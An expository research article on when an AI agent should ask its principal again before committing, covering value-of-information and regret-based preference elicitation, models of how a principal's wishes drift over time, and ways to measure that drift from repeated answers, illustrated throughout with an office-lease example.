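# When an AI agent should ask its principal again: query models and instructions that change over time

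## How an agent asks its principal, and how an answer goes out of date

An AI agent is software that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It might book flights, edit code or negotiate with suppliers. Principals rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent in doubt can send a query, which is a question about what the principal wants. Queries matter most before a commitment, meaning an action that is hard or impossible to undo. An agent therefore has more reason to ask before signing a ten-year lease than before booking a restaurant table, which it can cancel in a minute.

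Researchers represent a principal's wishes as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the principal wants them. The older literature on preference elicitation (the study of how to learn people's preferences by asking them questions) uses "utility function" for much the same thing. The principal knows the function at least well enough to answer questions about it, but the agent does not know it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the usual formal version, the assistance game, in which a human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. The same reward function scores both, and only the human observes the parameter that determines it.

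Every query takes some of the principal's time and attention and delays the task, so most research on queries concerns which question to ask and when to stop. Far less research considers the age of an answer, which is the time between the answer and the action that relies on it, because the standard models assume the principal's wishes stay fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes most alignment methods for this assumption, since people's preferences change through adaptation, learning, reflection and drift.

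### The office lease

We use one example throughout. In January a principal, the head of a small firm, tells her agent that she prefers office site A to site B. The agent spends the spring on negotiations and paperwork, and in July it signs a long lease. Should it have asked her again before signing?

We assume for illustration that a lease on the site she wants is worth 100 points to her, a lease on the other site is worth nothing, and each query subtracts 5 points.

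We assume for now that the agent should follow the wishes she has on the day of signing. If she wanted A in January and wants B in July, then signing for A in July is a mistake, even though the agent did what she told it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral preferences shift over time, leaves open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference or the later one, so the assumption needs a defence, which we give later.

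### Asking when the answer is worth its cost

In the Bayesian model, which Boutilier set out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), the agent holds a probability distribution over the reward functions its principal might have. Call this distribution its belief, b. If the agent had to act at once, it would take the decision with the highest expected reward, and that reward is the value of acting now:

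V(b) = the maximum, over decisions d, of Σ b(θ) · R(d, θ)

Here θ stands for one candidate reward function, R(d, θ) is the score of decision d under it, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Now suppose the agent puts query q and hears answer y. Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief, b after y, and the best decision may change with it. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the average improvement:

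EVOI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b after y) − V(b)

This sum runs over the possible answers. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines it in the same way. If the EVOI of the agent's best query is greater than the utility lost by asking, the agent asks. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose that just before the January conversation, the agent gives A a 60% chance of being her choice. If it signed then, it would sign for A and expect 60 points. A perfectly reliable answer would raise that to 100, an EVOI of 40. But people misspeak, so suppose the response noise ε, the chance that an answer misreports what she wants at that moment, is 10%. The agent then has a 58% chance of hearing "A", after which its belief in A is 93%, and a 42% chance of hearing "B", after which its belief in B is 86%. It follows the answer in both cases, and the answer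 is wrong 10% of the time on average, so it expects 90 points. The EVOI is therefore 30, which is more than the 5 points lost by asking, so the agent should ask.

A query is valuable because the reply might change the agent's decision. If the agent had started out 95% sure of A, even the answer "B" would have left A ahead, and the same query would have had no value.

Two groups have recently built this rule into assistants that run on large language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice "clarify or commit" and has the language model itself estimate the probabilities. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal,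 with the same penalty per question, and the agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a rule based on a confidence threshold had stopped.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks, its method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method asked less and relied on corrections instead. An agent signing a lease can't do the same, because once it has signed, its principal's correction comes too late to help.

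Neither set of results shows how an agent should treat old answers, because the researchers kept the user's goal fixed throughout each episode. Boutilier explicitly makes the same assumption in his mathematical formulation, where "the underlying utility function u never changes" and a decision ends the process. In the model by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user's intent is drawn at random once, at the start, and the agent's belief is the product of its prior and one factor for each message the user has sent. These factors don't depend on when the messages arrived, so an answer from January has the same weight in July as it had on the day it was given.

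This has an odd result in the office example. After hearing "A" in January, the agent is 93% sure she wants A. In July it considers asking the same question again and works out what each reply would do, treating errors in her replies as independent (the usual assumption, which Vendrov and colleagues also make). Another "A" would make it surer, while a "B" would cancel the January answer and return its belief to the original 60%, so it would still sign for A. No single reply can change the decision, so the EVOI of asking again is exactly zero, however much time has passed. Even if she called in July, unprompted, to say that she now wanted B, the agent would sign for A.

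Boutilier points out that looking one query ahead can undervalue a series of queries, and that applies here. Two replies of "B" in a row would change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent plans to ask once more, and a second time only if the first reply is "B". The plan gains about 4.7 points from the replies but loses about 5.8 on average from asking, so it still isn't worthwhile. It would be if asking lost few enough points, but only as a check on whether the principal misspoke in January. The model assigns zero probability to her having changed her mind since then, so that possibility adds nothing to the 4.7 points.

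### Asking to shrink the worst case

A designer may have no probabilities to start from, or may not trust them. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, offer a method that does without. (A Markov decision process is a model of a sequence of decisions in which each action affects the next situation.) The agent keeps a feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the answers so far, and works through three quantities:

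- The regret of a decision under one reward function is the reward of the best decision minus the reward of this one.
- The maximum regret of a decision is its largest regret over the whole feasible set.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any decision can achieve, and the agent picks the decision that achieves it.

Suppose the agent knows only that site A is worth between 40 and 90 points to the principal and site B between 30 and 70. If it signs for A, the worst case is that A is worth 40 and B 70, a loss of 30. If it signs for B, the worst case is a loss of 60. It therefore leans towards A, with a minimax regret of 30.

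Queries reduce that figure. One rule that Regan and Boutilier test is to ask about the midpoint of the widest interval, in this case "Is A worth at least 65 to you?" If she says yes, the lower bound on A rises to 65, and the worst loss from choosing A falls to 5. B now has the widest interval, so the agent next asks whether B is worth at least 50. If she says no, B is worth less than 50 and A at least 65, so the minimax regret is zero and the agent has proved that A is best.

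The method can work with few queries. Regan and Boutilier ran it on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Their better rule for choosing queries, which targets the rewards that most affect the current plan, reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no queries on average, with about two thirds of the original uncertainty remaining. In a simulated problem of sharing computing resources between servers, it needed queries about only 12% of the reward values. The method also gives a stronger guarantee than an expected value does, because no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the minimax regret, whichever reward function in the feasible set is the true one.

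A limitation of the method is that each answer permanently removes part of the feasible set. The method also assumes that answers contain no noise; Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. When they compute the worst case, they require one consistent reward function across all time steps, because letting the rewards vary from stage to stage "grants the adversary too much power". That restriction is sensible if the principal's wishes are fixed, but it rules out a change of mind between January and July, which is what the agent ought to worry about.

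Suppose that by July, A is worth 45 points to her and B is worth 65. If the agent signs for A without asking again, she loses 20 points, even though the agent calculated that the largest possible loss was zero. If it asks again whether A is worth at least 65 and she now says no, no reward function satisfies both this answer and her earlier one, so the feasible set is empty and minimax regret is undefined. The Bayesian agent can at least explain a contradiction, even if its explanation is wrong. An agent with hard bounds has to discard something, and the method gives no rule for choosing what.

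### Asking in the middle of a task

An agent that can ask at any moment may still rely on out-of-date answers. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot controller that considers pairs of possible next actions at each step. It computes the expected value of information (EVOI) of asking which action the human prefers, and asks about the best pair if that value exceeds a set threshold. In simulated driving and in pushing objects around, it scored higher than the alternatives with fewer queries. The paper lists the "changing preferences of human users" among the reasons why robots need to adapt after training. But it assumes that the human has a single hidden goal within a run, and the robot gives every past answer the same weight, however old it is. This hardly matters during one short drive, but the formula would need to change for a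 six-month negotiation.

In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (2019), Perrault and Boutilier describe a home heating controller that alternates between asking and acting indefinitely. People find it easier to compare conditions they have felt recently, so in the model both the burden of a query and the noise in the response depend on the recent past. The agent therefore has reason to choose carefully when to ask. The recent past doesn't affect how long an answer stays valid, however, because changes in the state of the house "never change the reward". The model can't represent someone who comes to like a cooler bedroom during the winter.

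So an agent that is free to ask again also needs some account of why an answer it already has might fail.

### Why an old answer fails

The simplest reason an answer goes out of date is that the principal's wishes have changed. In January she cared most about being near her clients, but by July she cares more about her staff's commute. This change is called drift, whether it is sudden or gradual. Her January answer is now stale, because it was right when she gave it but no longer matches what she wants.

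An answer can also go out of date when the reward function hasn't changed. Boutilier's model starts from a "decision scenario", which has a fixed set of choices whose effects the agent knows. An answer about A and B applies only to the scenario in which the principal gave it. Suppose she scores a site by starting at 100 and subtracting a point for each minute of the average commute and another for each thousand pounds of monthly rent. Site A, at 20 minutes and £30,000, scores 50. Site B, at 35 minutes and £25,000, scores 40, so she says "A". In May the landlord of A raises the rent to £45,000. A now scores 35, so B is the better site by the same rule she used in January, and her answer is out of date. Her answer would also be insufficient if a third site, C, became available, because "A over B" contains no information about C.

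The agent can often discover changed circumstances without asking the principal what she wants, for instance by reading the landlord's letter, but sometimes only a person knows the relevant fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark, Ask2Decide, in which an operator holds the day's notes and the agent has only a brief and the records. A solver computes how much worse the decision could be if the agent never learned of a given note. This measures the value of asking about facts, which is different from asking someone what she wants.

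Some answers are wrong from the start. The principal may have misreported her preference, or the agent may have misread a clear reply. Boutilier's model gives each type of query fixed rates of false yeses and false noes, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an assistant that acts on the wrong reading of an ambiguous request. A calculation can include both kinds of error in ε, since both leave the agent with a record that never matched the principal's wishes. Questions about things people have not experienced are especially risky. Perrault and Boutilier mention an apartment-hunting agent that asks its user to compare flats she has never seen, and they cite figures showing that home buyers visit ten homes on average and that 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside. A principal who chose between two offices from floor plans in January is in much the same position.

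Error and drift can be hard to tell apart. Suppose she visits site A in May and finds the traffic noise unbearable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes people's learning about their own desires from genuine changes of value, which leave them no better informed than before. By that distinction, the visit exposed an error, because she had wanted quiet all along and her January answer failed to reflect it. If she had come to care about quiet only after taking up different work, that would be drift.

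The distinction matters because the causes depend on time in different ways. The principal's wishes have more time to drift as an answer ages, and how much to discount an old answer depends on how those wishes change. An error in a January answer does not grow by July. Circumstances change with events, so a letter about the rent can make an answer from the day before out of date, while a year-old answer may still hold in a quiet market. A reply of "B" in July could result from any of these causes, but the static Bayesian agent always attributes it to error because its model contains no other explanation.

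## Describing how the principal's wishes change

A designer who wants an agent to account for changes in its principal's wishes has to specify a model of how they change. The choice of model determines how much the agent should rely on an answer of a given age.

Over a long enough period, a principal's wishes will almost certainly change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the extreme example of running the same reward-learning method on the same person 80 years apart. The two runs would produce different reward functions because people's judgements depend on their state of mind at the time. An agent's own behaviour can also cause such changes, but the simplest models assume they don't depend on what the agent does.

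### Switching between two wishes

Suppose the principal wants either A or B, and she always has the same small chance of swapping in the next day or week. The switching rate λ is that chance per unit of time. Mathematicians call this a telegraph process, and *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) gives its equation. Write p for the chance that she wants A, and a for the age of her answer. Probability leaves A at the rate λp and arrives from B at the rate λ(1 − p), so

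dp/da = λ(1 − p) − λp = λ(1 − 2p)

The gap between p and one half therefore shrinks exponentially, at the rate 2λ. If A and B were equally likely before she answered, and her answer had response noise ε, then p starts at 1 − ε. The chance that the answer matches her wishes at age a is

½ + (½ − ε)e^(−2λa)

This example uses an assumed λ of 0.02 a month, since estimating λ from data is a separate problem, and sets ε = 0. After six months, there is a 10.7% chance that her wish is the opposite of what it was. The chance that she has changed her mind at least once is slightly higher, at 11.3%, because she may have changed it and then changed it back. With ε = 10%, the answer has an 81% chance of being right after six months. This chance falls towards 50% as the answer ages, and the agent's advantage over a coin toss halves about every 17 months.

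The agent in the office example started from uneven odds, but its belief just after the answer decays in the same way. Its confidence in A falls from 93% in January to 84% by July.

*Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) reviews a version with discrete steps, which researchers use to study how people and animals make decisions. In this version, h is the chance of a flip between one observation and the next. If h = 0, old evidence keeps its full weight, so the static Bayesian agent is a special case. If h = ½, only the latest observation is informative. If h is above ½, the wish tends to alternate, as when someone wants the heating low every summer and high every winter. A constant λ can't produce this pattern, because h then never exceeds ½, however long the agent waits.

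The principal can also switch from A to B at a different rate than from B to A, as in the model in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2015). Suppose she abandons A at a rate of 0.03 a month and B at a rate of 0.01. In the long run she wants A only 25% of the time, and the chance that a noiseless answer of "A" still holds after *a* months is 25% + 75% × e^(−0.04*a*). This chance is 84% after six months and falls below half after about 27. If the agent still can't reach her by then, it should choose B, even though she has only ever answered "A".

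A switching model suits instructions with a few distinct settings, such as which site to lease or whether the agent may sign without the principal's approval. These reversals often have a visible cause. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, uses conversations in which an event implies a new preference before the user states it. A constant switching rate λ averages over such events, so an agent that learns the principal's main client has moved should use a higher rate for that month than for a month without such an event.

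A designer who has a record of past behaviour but no value for λ could start with *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives a fast algorithm for finding reward functions that explain the behaviour with as few switches as possible. These functions describe the past, but the designer still needs a rate to forecast how long the current wish will last.

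### Gradual drift

Some wishes come in degrees. Let m be the number of points by which the principal preferred A to B when she answered, as best the agent could tell, and let v be the variance of that estimate. In a random walk, her true lead for A then takes small independent steps up or down. At age a the agent's best estimate is still m, but its variance has grown to

v + σ²a

where σ² is the variance that each month adds. The chance that she still prefers A is Φ(m/√(v + σ²a)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

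Suppose she preferred A by exactly 10 points in January and the monthly steps have a standard deviation of 3.3 points. By July there is a 10.8% chance that she prefers B, almost the same as in the switching example. But in this model the chance depends on how strongly she preferred A. If she had preferred it by only 2 points, the chance would be 40%, and if she had preferred it by 30 points, it would be about 0.01%. An agent that models her preference as a random walk therefore needs to record the strength of that preference.

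A mean-reverting model (the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process) adds a pull towards a usual level μ, at a rate κ. If the agent knew the lead exactly when she answered, then at age a

expected lead = μ + (m − μ)e^(−κa)

variance = (σ²/2κ)(1 − e^(−2κa))

The variance levels off at σ²/2κ, so an answer past a certain age becomes hardly any less certain. The table gives the chance that the principal has come to prefer B, using the assumed figures above and, for mean reversion, a usual lead of 10 points with κ = 0.1 per month.

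| Age of answer | Switching | Random walk | Mean-reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 10.7% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| 1 year | 19.1% | 19.1% | 7.8% |
| 2 years | 30.9% | 26.8% | 8.7% |
| 5 years | 45.5% | 34.8% | 8.8% |

The switching and random-walk models agree at six months and a year but differ by a factor of 16 at one month. Under switching, a preference can reverse the day after the principal answers, while under the random walk it needs time to drift ten points. The choice of model therefore matters most for recent answers, which an agent might otherwise assume are safe to trust.

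Mean reversion can also make the principal's current preference likely to be the opposite of her last answer. Suppose she usually prefers B by 5 points, but in January she had just returned from a pleasant visit to A and preferred it by 10. By July there is a 30% chance that she prefers B again, and after 11 months she is more likely to prefer B than A.

Much of the work on these models comes from sport, where researchers estimate players' changing skills from match results, much as an agent estimates the worth of options from answers to "A or B?". *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) lets the analyst build a pattern of change from simple components. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) discusses when to prefer mean reversion to a random walk, and suggests separate rates of change for the playing season and the off-season.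 A designer could similarly use a larger σ while the principal's firm is reorganising. However, the results from sport don't show that people's wishes change in the same way as players' skills.

By that analogy, a random walk suits quantities with no usual level to return to, such as how much extra rent the principal would pay for a shorter commute, while mean reversion suits those that have one, such as preferred room temperature or appetite for risk.

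### Hidden modes

A person's wishes often change together. A driver stuck behind a slow car may suddenly care more about speed and less about keeping her distance. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) represents such changes with a small number of modes, or moods, each with its own reward function. The weights w define the reward function in each mode, and the parameters θ govern how the person moves between modes. Bıyık calls w and θ together the reward dynamics. The robot can't observe the mode directly, so it learns both w and θ from the person's choices.

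Moves between modes depend on what the person has just experienced. If she is in mode m and has just seen a stretch of driving q, her chance of moving to mode m′ is

P(m → m′) ∝ G(m, m′) × exp(U(m′, q))

The designer fills in the table G beforehand with the person's natural tendency to move from each mode to every other mode. U(m′, q), which depends on θ, scores how well mode m′ would have served her in that situation.

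Suppose the office principal has a growth mode, in which she prefers A, and a cost-cutting mode, in which she prefers B. She is now in growth mode. If the month's events favour neither mode, G gives her a 95% chance of staying there and a 5% chance of switching to cost-cutting. If she loses a large client and cost-cutting scores 4 units higher than growth, the chance that she switches rises to 74%. The age of her last answer therefore matters less than what has happened since she gave it.

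If the agent knows nothing about those events, it can use G alone. It applies the table once for each month that has passed and adds up the probabilities of all the modes in which the answer would be right. With two modes, this is the switching model in monthly steps, except that one switch can reverse many instructions at once. The agent may therefore also learn from a single reply about the budget what the principal now thinks about location, parking and the length of the lease. Old answers can also become right again. If the principal returns to growth mode, her January answer applies again, so the agent should file it under that mode instead of deleting it.

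To learn how people change modes, Bıyık's robot asks its questions in sequences. It shows one clip to set the person's mood, offers two continuations, and then offers two continuations of whichever she chose. In simulations, it learned the reward weights for both modes even with noisy answers, though it learned θ more slowly. In a study, ten people gave high ratings to driving that followed the learned weights, but the weights for the two modes were almost the same, and average rewards differed by only 6 to 12%. Bıyık calls the results inconclusive on whether people switch modes at all. He suggests that legal driving leaves little room for the modes to differ, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to provoke anger or frustration.

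The transition rule also uses little of the principal's history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) points out that if the next mode depends only on the current one, a model can't capture switches that come from accumulated experience, such as fatigue. Bıyık's rule also uses the latest experience, but it would still struggle to model a principal who loses patience with a landlord after the tenth unanswered email.

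### A principal who is still learning what she wants

A principal's answers can change while her underlying wishes stay the same, because she is still finding out what she likes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies this case using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour rather than from answers.

In the simplest example, a person chooses between two actions without knowing what either leads to. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana. An observer learns nothing about her tastes from her first choice but can learn about them from her second, because she repeats the first action if she liked the fruit and tries the other if she didn't. The observer can learn this way even if the outcomes are completely random. Watching an expert who knew they were random would reveal nothing, because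 she would have no reason to prefer either action.

Giles and Chan then simulated demonstrators moving around a five-by-five grid. Two squares each carried a reward of 0 to 4 points, making 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a 4% probability. Some demonstrators behaved like experts who made occasional mistakes. Others were learners, who started with no knowledge and updated their estimates after each attempt. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, it still gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled it most, because the learner's behaviour had not yet settled.

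An observer that allowed for learning but misjudged the details usually did much better. In one case, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings Giles and Chan tried. Learners could also be more informative than experts. On the grid, this happened when the demonstrators' choices were very noisy, but not when they were precise.

These experiments involved no human participants, and the problems were small enough for the observer to consider every possible reward function. The study is evidence that ignoring learning is harmful, but the demonstrators' rewards stayed fixed, so it doesn't measure the harm from ignoring drift.

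For an agent that relies on answers, the same idea suggests a formula in which experience replaces age. Suppose the principal would prefer A by D points if she knew both sites well. Her impression of that difference varies from one round of visits to the next with standard deviation s, and her answer reflects her average impression over n rounds. The chance that she names the right site is then

Φ(D√n/s)

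With D = 10 and s = 20, the formula gives 69% after one round of visits, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. It doesn't depend on the age of her answer, so asking again helps mainly if she has revisited the sites since she gave it. The formula suits choices that are new to her, such as a first office lease or an unfamiliar supplier.

### Matching the model to the instruction

A principal's instructions rarely all change in the same way. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve people over long periods, one user stops wanting spicy food and pork and starts wanting Cantonese dishes and durian. She still wants restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. An agent that assumed all of these preferences change at the same rate would either keep offering her pork or keep checking whether her delivery limit had changed.

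Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, build such differences into an agent's memory. Their test conversations include abrupt, gradual and recurring changes, as well as preferences that depend on context. The agent classes each preference as stable, contextual or transient, and its confidence fades as e^(−γa), where a is time in days and γ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 per day, respectively. After a week, 93%, 50% and 3% of the original confidence remains. Hossain and colleagues chose these rates because they worked best on generated conversations, so they aren't measurements of real people. Keeping the rates separate helped. When the system learned all three jointly, they collapsed towards a single value, and the share of genuine changes that the agent followed fell by 3.1 percentage points. Because the confidence fades to zero rather than to 50%, it should be read as a weight on memories,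 not as the probability that a wish still holds.

If a designer mistakes a sudden reversal for slow drift, the agent will be slow to believe its principal. Suppose the agent knows that she preferred A by 10 points in January. It expects her preference to change in monthly steps with a standard deviation of 1 point, and it assumes her ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. In June her main client moves, and she now prefers B by 30 points. The agent asks her in July how the sites compare, and she replies that B is 30 points better. A jump of 40 points is almost impossible in the agent's model, so it attributes nearly all of the difference to error, and its estimate only falls from 10 points in favour of A to 6.6. She would have to give the same rating four times before the agent favoured B.

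An agent that learns from its own past successes may have similar trouble. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that behaviour that was optimal before a change in reward can mislead a model afterwards, especially one trained to imitate successful histories.

Assuming mean reversion creates a different problem. Suppose the agent accepts that she now prefers B by 30 points, but believes that her usual preference is A by 10, with κ = 0.1 a month. It will treat her new wish as temporary and, if it hears nothing more from her, will go back to favouring A after about 14 months.

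The opposite mistake is to treat slow drift as switching. Suppose her preference for A shrinks by a point a month from 10 points, and the agent asks her every month which site she prefers. She truthfully answers "A" nine times. With λ = 0.02 and ε = 10%, the agent then assigns more than 99% probability to her preferring A, although her preference is down to one point and about to reverse. It would have predicted the reversal if it had asked how strongly she preferred A. The mistake does little harm at first, because the two sites are worth nearly the same to her when her preference reverses, but it does more harm as the drift continues. After a sudden reversal, the agent can lose the full difference in the sites' value to her at once.

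Less exact rules can work if the designer tunes them well. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues compared an ideal observer of a switching world with a simpler one that loses a constant fraction of its accumulated evidence per unit of time. When they set this loss rate to match the ideal observer's behaviour near its resting point, the simpler observer's accuracy never rose above about 84%, however much evidence arrived between switches, while the ideal observer's approached 100%. But Kilpatrick and colleagues report that linear approximations of this type can perform almost as well as the ideal observer.

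Some methods don't require the agent to know the pattern of change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses a learner that adjusts its estimate with a constant step size while the true reward jumps, without a model of those jumps. Because the step size never shrinks, old evidence keeps losing influence. A larger step lets the learner catch up with a reversal sooner, but it also makes it overreact to errors. Such a learner needs a steady stream of observations. An agent with one answer from January and a lease to sign in July has to rely much more on its assumptions about how wishes change.

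## Measuring how fast a principal's wishes change

The forecasts for the office lease assumed a switching rate λ of 0.02 a month. To estimate the rate from data, a researcher or an agent can ask someone the same question twice and see how often the answers differ. But people also contradict themselves when their wishes haven't changed.

### What a repeated question can measure

Suppose the principal answers "A or B?" twice, *a* months apart. Three events affect whether the answers match: she misreports her wish the first time, her wish ends up reversed by the second time, or she misreports it the second time. The answers differ if exactly one or all three happen. If two happen, they cancel out and the answers match.

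To turn this into a formula, score each event −1 if it happens and +1 if it doesn't. The product of the three scores is −1 exactly when the answers differ. An event with probability q has an average score of 1 − 2q, so each misreport contributes 1 − 2ε. Under the switching model, the chance of a reversal is ½(1 − e^(−2λa)), which contributes e^(−2λa). If the events are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Writing D for the disagreement rate,

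1 − 2D = (1 − 2ε)²e^(−2λa)

D = ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)²e^(−2λa)]

A single value of D can't determine both ε and λ. Suppose 18.1% of answers differ after six months. The table shows three explanations that fit this figure equally well, and how likely an answer is to be wrong at different ages under each one.

| Explanation | ε | λ per month | Wrong on the day | Wrong after 6 months | Wrong after 2 years |
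|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 10.1% | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Some of each | 5% | 0.02 | 5% | 14.6% | 32.8% |
| All drift | 0% | 0.038 | 0% | 18.1% | 41.8% |

An agent that believed the first row would not ask again just because an answer was old, while one that believed the last row would consider a two-year-old answer little better than a guess.

Repeating the question on the same day as the first answer, as well as six months later, separates noise from drift. Wishes have almost no time to drift within a day, so any same-day disagreement must be noise. If 9.5% of same-day answers differ, then (1 − 2ε)² = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, and ε = 0.05. After six months, D = 0.181, so 1 − 2D = 0.638. Dividing by 0.81 removes the noise and leaves e^(−12λ) = 0.788, so λ is 0.02 a month.

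Even with both rates known, two contradictory answers don't establish that the principal's wish has changed. With these values, if she says "A" in January and "B" in July, the probability that her wish has reversed is only 53%. Otherwise, one of the two answers was a misreport.

The early repeat doesn't have to be on the same day. With disagreement rates D₁ and D₂ at gaps a₁ and a₂,

λ = ln[(1 − 2D₁)/(1 − 2D₂)] / [2(a₂ − a₁)]

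Waiting a few days helps if people would otherwise remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose memory reduces same-day disagreement from 9.5% to 5% but has faded after six months. The calculation then counts some of the noise as drift and gives a λ of 0.029 instead of 0.02. The method also cannot detect persistent errors, because if the principal confuses the two sites in the same way both times, her answers agree.

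The method also needs a lot of data. If a researcher repeats 100 questions on the same day and another 100 after six months, and finds exactly the rates above, the 95% confidence interval for λ runs from below zero to about 0.043. With 1,000 questions in each group, it narrows to between 0.013 and 0.027. Few principals would answer that many questions, so most of the available evidence comes from pooling many people's answers.

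### Repeated moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten online sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to notice. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

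When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals chose their usual patient about 99% of the time. This fell to between 86 and 88% for the three pairs that divided participants in the second study.

These figures compare each answer with a person's usual choice, so they must be converted to the rate at which two single answers disagree before they go into the formula. Someone who chooses her usual patient 86% of the time will contradict herself in 24% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average disagreement on the divisive pairs is lower, at roughly 20%, because some participants never wavered while others were split almost evenly.

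If all of that is noise, ε is about 11% and answers don't get worse with age. If all of it is drift, people reverse their views about 1.5 times a month, and a month-old answer has a 52% chance of being right. Drift that fast is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the published figures. In the second study, participants saw each repeated pair twice per session. This is the short-gap comparison the formula needs, but Boerstler and colleagues combine those answers with the rest.

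The other results suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from close calls. People were less consistent when the two patients scored about equally on the factors they seemed to care about. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, by an average of 4.6 seconds on one pair. Also, when a window asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time on any of the repeated pairs.

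An agent therefore shouldn't assume a single value of ε for every question. If it measures noise by asking its principal whether she prefers a cheap, well-lit office to an expensive, dark one, it will be far too confident in her choice between two similar offices. If it instead picks questions because it is unsure of the answers, it will mostly repeat questions whose options she values almost equally, and it will overestimate the noise in her other answers.

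*Moral Change or Noise?* describes a larger study with the same kind of question. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, 6 to 20% of their answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual choice, depending on the pair. To test whether people's decisions became less alike as the gap between sessions grew, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on the same 10,000 random pairs. Agreement beyond chance fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

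That is better evidence of change than a count of contradictions, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally at every gap. But the change may have come from practice. Many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, which *Moral Change or Noise?* attributes either to fatigue or to people working out what they think. In either case, the change might slow once people are used to the task, so a rate measured in the first fortnight could overestimate the rate for the following year.

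Participants also differed widely from one another. The researchers split them at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated questions, and how similar their models were from one session to the next. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. In three of four tests, its error rate for that group also rose with the number of questions since training.

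### Choices that take effect immediately

The kidney decisions were hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied choices with immediate consequences, using HabitLab, their browser extension that helps people spend less time on websites such as Facebook. Users choose whether it should intervene at an easy, medium or hard level, or not at all. An easy intervention might show a timer, while a hard one might close the tab after a countdown. The extension asks users again on later visits.

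Most users initially wanted some intervention, but among the 1,240 who made at least 200 choices, 73% chose none by the 200th. To capture such a trend, a designer has to count changes in each direction separately and estimate a rate for each.

Despite this long-term change, a user's recent answer predicted the next one well. Kovacs and colleagues used their records to simulate asking less often, and predicted that each user would repeat her last recorded choice. The prediction was right 96.1% of the time if the extension asked at most once an hour, 94.7% at most once a day and 92.8% at most once a week.

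These figures don't fit a constant switching rate. The error rose by 1.4 percentage points between the hourly and daily schedules, and by 1.9 points between the daily and weekly ones, even though the second step adds about six times as much waiting. At a constant rate, the second step would have added roughly 8 points. The data may mix people who have settled on a level with newer users who are still experimenting, or people may depart briefly from their usual level and then return to it, as in the mean-reverting model. Either way, a designer who extrapolated from the first day would greatly overestimate the change over a week.

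The 92.8% figure might not apply to a new user, either. By the end, most long-term users were choosing no intervention on nearly every visit, so their next choice was easy to predict. Choices varied much more early on, when people were trying different levels.

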